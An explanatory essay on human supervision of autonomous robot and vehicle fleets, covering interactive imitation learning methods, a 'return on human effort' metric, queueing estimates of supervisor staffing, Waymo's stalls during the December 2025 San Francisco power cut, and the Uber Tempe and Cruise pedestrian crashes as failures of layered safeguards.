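Hoque and colleagues tested the methods on 100 simulated robots with 10 supervisors, in two walking tasks and one in which a robot hand turned a cube. In all three, robots completed the task more times with their method than with the alternatives. In the cube task, their method also needed more hard resets, possibly because the task was too hard for the policy and each reset gave the robot another chance to drop the cube.

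The simulated supervisors were fully trained policies that never got tired and could switch to another robot instantly, with complete knowledge of its situation. In a test with four real robot arms and two people, the method still performed better, but only slightly.

### Return on human effort

To compare the methods, Hoque and colleagues introduced a measure called return on human effort:

return on human effort = (M/N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

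M is the number of people and N is the number of robots. In the main experiments, the reward is 1 for each completed task, and one unit of human time is 100 time steps of one person's help. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero if nobody helps.

Suppose 10 people supervise 100 robots. With one method, the fleet completes 3,000 tasks using 299 units of help, for a score of 0.1 × 3,000 / 300 = 1. With another, it completes 2,400 tasks using 119 units, for a score of 0.1 × 2,400 / 120 = 2. The second method makes better use of people's time, but a company might still prefer the first if the 600 extra tasks are worth more to it than the 180 extra units of help.

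In the experiments, the proposed method scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives. The score tended to rise during training, which means the fleet's output grew faster than the total time people spent on it.

The measure counts only the time people spend helping. If the company in the example hired 10 more people who never received a request, M and the score would both double, but so would the wage bill. The measure could therefore mislead a company that wanted to cut its standby costs. It also reflects a robot's waiting time only through the tasks the robot fails to complete. A delay that may not matter in a warehouse matters a great deal for a car at a junction.

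### Supervisors with different habits

Fleet-DAgger assumes that all human supervisors would act identically, but one person may steer a robot around the left side of an obstacle and another around the right. A policy that averages the two drives into the obstacle, as with the dissimilar teachers in Rigter and colleagues' experiment. The networks may also output different routes that are equally good, which can falsely raise the novelty estimate. Hoque and colleagues suspect that such false alarms contributed to the smaller advantage in their test with real robot arms.

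Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *IIFL*, replace the usual policy with a network that assigns an "energy" to every possible action, with low values for suitable ones. Left and right can then both have low energy, while driving straight ahead has high energy. To detect novelty, the method trains two such networks, E₁ and E₂, and measures

disagreement = average of (E₂ − E₁) over actions network 1 favours + average of (E₁ − E₂) over actions network 2 favours

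If both networks assign an energy of 1 to left and to right, the disagreement is zero and the robot doesn't request help. If network 1 instead assigns 1 to left and 5 to right, network 2 does the opposite, and each always picks its preferred route, the disagreement is 4 + 4 = 8.

The first test was a simulated maze with two routes around an obstacle, followed by a corridor with wind that was absent from the demonstrations. Ordinary imitation failed in all 100 trials because it could not choose a route. An energy-based policy without later corrections got past the obstacle but failed in the wind every time. The full method succeeded in every trial after interactive training.

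In a harder test, 100 simulated robots stacked cubes under supervisors that followed four different expert policies. The new method completed an average of 26.7 tasks with a return on human effort of 7.84, compared with 7.0 tasks and a return of 2.30 for a Fleet-DAgger method. Each interactive method's return was almost exactly one hundredth of its average reward, so the methods must all have used about the same amount of human time. The new method did better because the robots learned more from each correction, not because they needed less help. Datta and colleagues also report a return 4.5 times that of the alternatives in a test with four real robot arms and two people.

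More recent designs such as UniIntervene++, with its learned intervening agent, could let each person serve more robots because fewer requests reach a person.

### How many people a fleet needs

In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) calculate how many remote supervisors driverless cars need to merge onto a motorway. The selector is a hand-designed test that, like a Simplex switch, allows for the worst case, assuming that every vehicle accelerates as hard as it can for the next t seconds. If both the merging car and a vehicle on the motorway could reach the merge point in that time, a supervisor takes control of the merging car. They set t at 5 to 8 seconds because people in an earlier study needed that long to take over safely. For example, a vehicle travelling at 25 m/s that can accelerate at 1 m/s² could cover 168 metres in 6 seconds.

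A merging car can't wait in a queue for a supervisor. The important figure is therefore the share of requests that arrive when every supervisor is busy. If requests arrive at rate λ and each supervisor can complete μ of them in the same time, the workload is A = λ/μ, roughly the average number of people the fleet keeps busy. With k supervisors,

share without a supervisor = (A^k / k!) / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^k / k!)

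The theorem also requires λ to be less than μ, but the formula holds without this condition because unanswered requests never form a queue.

The same formula applies to an invented fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each of which requests help for one minute every 10 hours. The fleet makes 100 requests an hour, which take 100 minutes of work, so A is 1.67 and fewer than two people are busy on average.

| People on duty | Requests that find everyone busy |
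|---|---|
| 2 | 34% |
| 4 | 6.2% |
| 6 | 0.56% |
| 8 | 0.028% |
| 10 | 0.0009% |

With two people, a third of the requests would not get immediate help, even though the average workload is less than two people's work. With eight, everyone would be busy for only about one request in 3,600.

Larger fleets need fewer people per vehicle, because random peaks and lulls partly cancel out. To keep the share below 0.1%, the fleet of 1,000 needs eight people, or one for every 125 vehicles. A fleet of 10,000 whose vehicles behave the same way needs 30, or one for every 333.

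Hickert and colleagues found that communication between vehicles can reduce the workload further. If a merging car has no information about a vehicle on the motorway, it has to allow for the whole 168 metres. If that vehicle transmits its planned path, the merging car needs to allow only for the vehicle's length and a safety buffer. Cars that also adjust their speed to let others merge can reduce the number of supervisors by orders of magnitude, according to the analysis. More driverless cars require more supervisors when there is no communication, but with cooperation the number of supervisors per car falls as driverless cars become more common.

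These calculations assume that vehicles request help independently of one another. If all 1,000 vehicles in the example instead requested help within 10 minutes, they would create 1,000 minutes of work, and the company would need at least 100 people to keep up. The eight people who are enough on an ordinary day would take 125 minutes to clear the requests, and the average wait would be almost an hour.

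### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo had more than 800 robotaxis in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and then take turns. But a car may first ask remote staff to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and they worked during smaller power cuts. During a larger power cut, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road for a reply.

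The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the remote staff give advice but do not drive the cars, and that only a special team in the United States, which handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle. The car's software therefore controlled the driving, and it also determined when to consult a person.

The cars got through the early stages of the power cut without many problems, according to testimony by Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, reported in The Voice of San Francisco. Problems grew towards evening, as the cars met more dark junctions and made more requests. At 4 p.m. Waymo told reporters that it was still serving the city. It paused the service at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), 15 minutes after the mayor texted its chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine.

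Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also stalled for at least two minutes more than 1,500 times, roughly once for every five crossings. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary of the city's hearing by the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), both give this figure as more than 1,500 robotaxis. Waymo had only about 800 cars in the area, so the figure is almost certainly a number of stops, and some cars must have stalled more than once. GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports almost 1,600 stops.

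The transportation authority counted at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve 62 or 63 cars by hand, and in two cases first responders did it themselves.

First responders who phoned Waymo also had to wait. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The power cut had overloaded both the staff who answer the cars and the separate staff who answer the emergency services.

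### Why the staff could not keep up

Waymo (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance staff are on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one person for every 43. These figures are from February 2026, and the fleet was slightly smaller during the power cut. The company also reports more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes a week, so in normal conditions the average ride uses less than two minutes of their time, even if they are never idle.

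Requests during the power cut could easily have exceeded that capacity. If 800 cars each requested a one-minute check every 10 minutes, they would occupy 80 people, more than Waymo had on duty for all its cities. The real rate may have been quite different, as Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or the time each one took.

Outsiders also cannot compare these figures across the industry. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven companies how often people intervene to help their vehicles, and none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without that number and the average length of an intervention, they cannot work out how many staff a fleet needs even on an ordinary day.

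Delays also seem to have caused further delays. According to a Stanford CIS commentary, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Fleet-DAgger also treats robots as independent, so its ranking can't account for cases where helping one robot would free six behind it.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This distinction is only partly useful, because the software created the demand for confirmation and managers decided how many people would be there to meet it, so either could have prevented the backlog. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, emphasises staffing. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco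 outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), she calls for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

### What changed afterwards

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests for help. It sent its whole fleet an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. In the invented example, if only a tenth of the vehicles requested help in an emergency, the company would need 10 people instead of 100.

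The remedy also removes some human checks. The more often staff had corrected what the car was about to do, rather than just confirming it, the greater the risk of removing them. Waymo's account includes no figures on how often this happened.

Treating a dark junction as a four-way stop is also less reliable during a large power cut, because police officers may direct traffic at the busiest junctions, as they did in December. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 for a software update because of problems at junctions under manual control and in closed motorway lanes. A car that crosses dark junctions more decisively must be able to recognise an officer telling it to wait.

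At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives said the company had also given hotline staff more training, introduced a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first and improved staffing during major incidents. They could not say how many people they had added. Jain said the company could increase the supply of remote staff as demand rose, and that their location, partly in the Philippines, had made no difference in December. Since July 2026, California has required companies to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The limit does not cover requests from stalled cars, which can still wait longer for an answer.

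Later incidents had other causes, so they don't show whether the update for dark junctions works. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck on 4 July 2026 in the only parking area for the city's fireworks. The article does not attribute the jam to a shortage of remote staff, but the head of the firefighters' union described a chain reaction in which one car stops and the cars behind it stop too.

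Waymo's cars have made opposite errors in floods. In May 2026, the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). On 18 November, its cars in San Francisco blocked traffic by stopping at flooded streets. Waymo had reduced its fleet before the storm, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), but some cars stalled before it paused the service at about 11 a.m. Before the next storms, it paused all San Francisco service indefinitely from 4 a.m. on 23 November, according to Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026).

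### When every machine needs help at once

The argument for combining supervisors assumes that a person can help in the states where the learned policy is unreliable. With one person per machine, this depends mainly on whether the person is competent and attentive. If one person serves 40 machines, it also depends on whether the other 39 need help at the same time. Unfamiliar states often have a common cause, such as a power cut, a flood or a software fault. Because the whole fleet runs the same policy, the same conditions are likely to trigger requests from many machines at once, so the person is least available when the policy is least reliable.

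Average figures can hide this. The invented fleet of 1,000 vehicles makes about 876,000 ordinary requests a year. With eight people on duty, about 245 of these arrive when all eight are busy. If all 1,000 vehicles also requested help on one evening and none got it in time, the staff would have failed in the only emergency of the year, but the company could still report that it had answered more than 99.8% of requests promptly.

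In the first section's example, a selector that can always reach a person in novel episodes has an average cost of 0.30. If nobody is ever free and the rules have to handle those episodes, the cost rises to 0.60. That is still less than half the cost of the learned policy alone, so a good fallback preserves much of the benefit. But the example treats each failure as separate. On a real street, a car that stops safely can still block an ambulance, and a hundred stopped cars can do much more than a hundred times the damage of one.

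Employing enough supervisors for the evening with the most requests for help would mean paying most of them to do nothing on all other days, which would remove the savings from having each person supervise many cars. Pooling staff across cities helps during a local power cut, since most of the fleet is elsewhere and needs help no more often than usual. It helps much less if a faulty update reaches every car on the same day.

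Requests with a shared cause are also likely to be similar, so one answer may serve many cars. In December, hundreds of cars in effect requested permission to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A person who recognised the pattern could have answered once for the whole city, and Waymo's update does something close to this. But any mistake in a shared answer would affect every car that receives it, and junctions with police officers would still need separate answers.

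Pausing the service also lets one human decision cover the whole fleet. Pausing works best before the cars are in trouble. In December, Waymo paused when many cars were already stuck, and people had to collect dozens of them. In late November 2026, it kept its cars off the streets before the storms arrived. A taxi company can do this because its passengers usually have other ways to travel. An operator of ambulances or rescue robots would have to keep them running through the storm, with enough people available to help the machines.

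## Two crashes in which the backup layers failed

Each of Uber's test cars in Arizona carried a person, so none had to wait for a remote operator to be free, but one still killed a pedestrian in Tempe on 18 March 2018. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian and then dragged her about 6 metres. Both cars combined learned components with responses that engineers had written, and both companies relied on people to handle what the software couldn't.

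### The last six seconds in Tempe

The fullest account of the first crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. A Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own driving system was travelling at about 44 mph, at night, on a road with street lights. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no pedestrian crossing. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away.

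| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
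| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. To predict an object's path, it combined the object's earlier positions with a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, it discarded the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", so it treated them as stationary. It could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it consistently classified that person as a pedestrian.

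At an ordinary walking pace, she would have moved more than a metre sideways every second, so two positions a second apart would have shown where she was going. The unstable labels probably came from a learned classifier, and the rule that discarded her earlier positions made them much more dangerous. Uber's engineers must also have been able to imagine the situation, because the company's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for people who cross in such places.

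### Why the car did not brake

Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. Its engineers therefore defined an emergency as any situation that required braking at more than 7 m/s², or braking that increased faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

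If the danger remained, the software calculated whether braking within those two limits could still prevent the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it only sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually, so its response was weakest in the most serious emergencies.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from where it hit the woman. The car covered almost 19 of those metres during the one-second delay. The recorded speeds can be used to estimate roughly how other responses would have worked from the same moment.

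| Response from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Actual response | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking within both of Uber's limits | About 35 mph |
| Immediate braking up to 7 m/s², building up four times as fast | About 23 mph |
| Immediate full braking at 9 m/s², which the tyres and road allowed | Car stops about 1.6 metres short |

These estimates ignore brake lag, and a lag of a tenth of a second would eliminate the last row's margin. Even so, they suggest that removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered more.

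### The factory braking system

Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, which was available when a person drove but switched off when Uber's experimental system took over. According to the NTSB, the companies said it was switched off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the car's brake module had no way to prioritise if both systems sent it commands.

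Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo specified the pedestrian function only up to 43 mph, roughly the car's speed when the brakes would have come on. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, produced better evidence by driving a standard XC90 at a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

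Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash. By then it had changed the frequency of its own radars and agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority, so the two systems could run together.

### The operator

With the factory braking off and Uber's braking held back, the operator was the only remaining protection. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. This estimate seems cautious because it appears to subtract the full 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop from the time left before impact. A braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time, so full braking about 1.1 seconds before the impact would have been just enough to stop in time.

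The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving during the trip looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using a tablet that showed the route and let her record unusual events, but its records showed no such use. Her streaming account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

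Uber had cameras that could have revealed this, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. In the 11 months to February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Nobody seems to have checked this operator's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance a few months earlier.

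Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second person, who recorded unusual events. Uber then gave this task to the driver because the new tablet made it easier and because the company could run more cars with one person in each. The change removed someone who could have helped watch the road and might have objected to the driver's phone use.

Each of these choices was understandable on its own, but each relied on another layer without accounting for how that layer had been weakened. The software could withhold braking because a person was there to act, and one person seemed enough because the software seldom needed help.

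### Why reliable automation is hard to watch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave the operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that good automation makes both jobs harder. Skills fade without practice, and a person who hasn't been controlling the process needs time to understand its current state. The operator also has to check a machine that the company installed because it does the job better than a person.

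She also drew on vigilance research, which found that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Another irony is that the most successful systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get so little practice dealing with failures.

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested the effect in a simple flight simulator. Their 24 participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for half of the participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others. The constant-reliability group caught about a third of the faults the system missed, while the other group caught about four fifths. Participants caught faults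 very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task.

The last result suggests that other tasks are much of the reason people miss failures, which is an argument against giving a driver a tablet to operate. The system in the experiment also failed far more often than a driverless car does. The NTSB cites other research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when they are rare, so people supervising a car could well do worse than those in the experiment.

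The NTSB calls the operator's long distraction a typical effect of such complacency, but this explains only part of her behaviour. She put the phone in the console before leaving the garage, and the show had already started, so she seems to have decided not to watch the road for much of the trip. Bainbridge's argument about vigilance concerns people who are trying to pay attention. Shorter shifts help such people, but preventing deliberate inattention requires checks on camera recordings.

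### The San Francisco crash

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the second crash from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the engineering firm Exponent on the technical causes and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators. The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light while a pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against her signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because of oncoming traffic.

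| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath |
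| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff receive live video and sound |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The robotaxi had been accelerating while she was still in its lane, because a learned model correctly predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. Almost five seconds before the impact, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the software didn't consider collisions between other road users, so it couldn't slow down in case one put her back in its lane.

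Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the robotaxi accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan. But according to the timeline, from about two seconds before the impact the software recognised her only now and then. It eventually braked because it detected something in the road ahead, without identifying it as a person.

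Cruise says in its statement that the car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent's figures contradict this, because the car would have avoided contact if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane. Few human drivers could react that fast, but companies often present fast reactions as a main advantage of driverless cars.

### The right response to a different crash

Engineers had programmed the car to pull over after certain collisions, so that it wouldn't block traffic or remain in danger. The industry calls the resulting stop a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term refers only to a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash, so another action could still be safer.

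The woman had gone under the front of the car, but the software classified the collision as a side impact, for which pulling over was a suitable response. The roof-mounted sensors had a poor view of the area close to the car's body, and the software's record of her position just before the impact was unreliable. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

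Exponent found no hardware or software that failed to work as designed. As in the earlier example of braking on a wet road, the rule ran correctly but relied on wrong information about the situation. For someone under the car, pulling over was far more dangerous than staying still. The crash is direct evidence that a response isn't safe just because engineers wrote it and can predict what it will do.

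Other automatic responses in the same car worked better. The software braked for an object it couldn't identify, presumably because of a rule that treated unknown obstacles as possible people. Later, the woman's body held back the left front wheel and made it spin. The software detected that the car wasn't moving as commanded and stopped it after about 6 metres, although the pullover could have continued for 30. Unlike the pullover, neither response depended on a correct diagnosis of what had happened, which had to be made in the seconds when the sensors were least able to provide it.

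### What the remote staff knew

Contractors in Arizona assisted Cruise's cars, but nobody watched each car continuously. Within seconds of the impact, the car sent the contractors a three-second video of the collision, followed by live video and sound when the car was already pulling over. One contractor described seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Koopman concludes that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately, while Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco had to work it out early the next morning.

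The staff had no chance to prevent the pullover in San Francisco, because the car began to move a twentieth of a second after stopping and didn't need their permission. Waiting for them would have carried little risk, since the car was already stationary. In Tempe, by contrast, the software waited for a person when it should have braked.

Regulators then did not get a clear account of the dragging. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company's first meetings with officials on 3 October. Staff planned to play the full video and let officials ask about it. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The law firm interviewed 88 current and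 former employees and contractors but no regulators, so this account of the company's intentions comes mainly from people who worked for it.

### When layers fail together

Suppose that a car has three layers of protection and that each misses 1 dangerous case in 100. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same case at a rate of

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or 1 in a million. Now suppose that 1 case in 1,000 defeats all three layers, perhaps because it involves something that all of them handle badly. The joint rate is then about 1 in 1,000, even though each layer still misses only 1 in 100 overall.

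Testing the layers separately wouldn't reveal this. In 10,000 dangerous cases, each layer would miss about 100, and someone would have to compare the three lists to find the ten cases on all of them. Improving the layers in other cases would hardly reduce the joint rate, which would still be 1 in 1,000 even if they missed only the shared cases. Even a fourth layer that missed 1 case in 10 would reduce it to 1 in 10,000, provided that its misses were unrelated to those of the other three.

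In Tempe, the layers also weakened each other. The factory braking was off, so its miss rate was 100%. The operator's was 34%, if every moment she spent looking down counts as a miss. If Uber's software had a miss rate of 1 in 100, a figure assumed here for illustration, the joint rate would be 0.01 × 1 × 0.34, or about 1 in 300. The other two layers made the actual arrangement much weaker than three layers that each miss 1 in 100.

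In San Francisco, the software's tracking, its diagnosis of the collision and its decision to pull over all relied on much the same record of nearby objects, so one error affected all three. The remote staff did not share that error, because they could see from the video that the car had hit a person, but they received this information too late to use it.

### Remedies

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of safeguards against their complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's own actions and Arizona's insufficient oversight. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to require a safety report from every company that tests driverless cars on public roads, and to evaluate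 these reports. At the time, the reports were voluntary and nobody evaluated them. The NTSB also asked Arizona to approve companies' safety plans before allowing tests, and Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system.

Uber changed all the layers before it resumed testing in December 2018.

| Layer | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Path prediction | Lost an object's earlier positions when its class changed | Kept them, and allowed for people crossing anywhere |
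| Emergency response | Waited one second, and didn't brake hard if it couldn't prevent the crash | Braked without the delay, even if only to reduce the impact |
| Factory braking | Off while Uber's system drove | On |
| People | One operator, with rare checks of recordings | Two operators, with an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds |

In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, a revised version of the software began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. This is weak evidence about other crashes, because Uber already knew what had gone wrong in this one. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but this doesn't show that the original worry about them was unfounded, because by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs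 about 9 metres to stop, compared with about 28 at 44 mph, so it can wait longer before braking hard.

Pennsylvania responded in July 2018 with guidance that tests above 25 mph should have a second operator, or a single operator with extra training. Arizona had not changed its requirements by the end of 2019. California required companies to report how often their systems disengaged, but critics objected that a company could improve its figures by letting the software stay in control in riskier situations.

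After the San Francisco crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that Cruise paused its driverless service everywhere and that its chief executive and other senior managers resigned. In November 2023 the company recalled 950 cars for a software update meant to keep them stationary after similar collisions. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

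*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by keeping a safety driver in the car while the technology was still under development, or by having the car wait for remote confirmation before moving after it hit a pedestrian. The Tempe crash suggests that a safety driver might easily miss the moments before a collision, but even an inattentive one would probably notice running over somebody. Waiting for confirmation depends on remote staff being available, and they were badly overloaded during the San Francisco power cut. But this rule would add very few requests, because collisions with pedestrians are much rarer than dark traffic lights.
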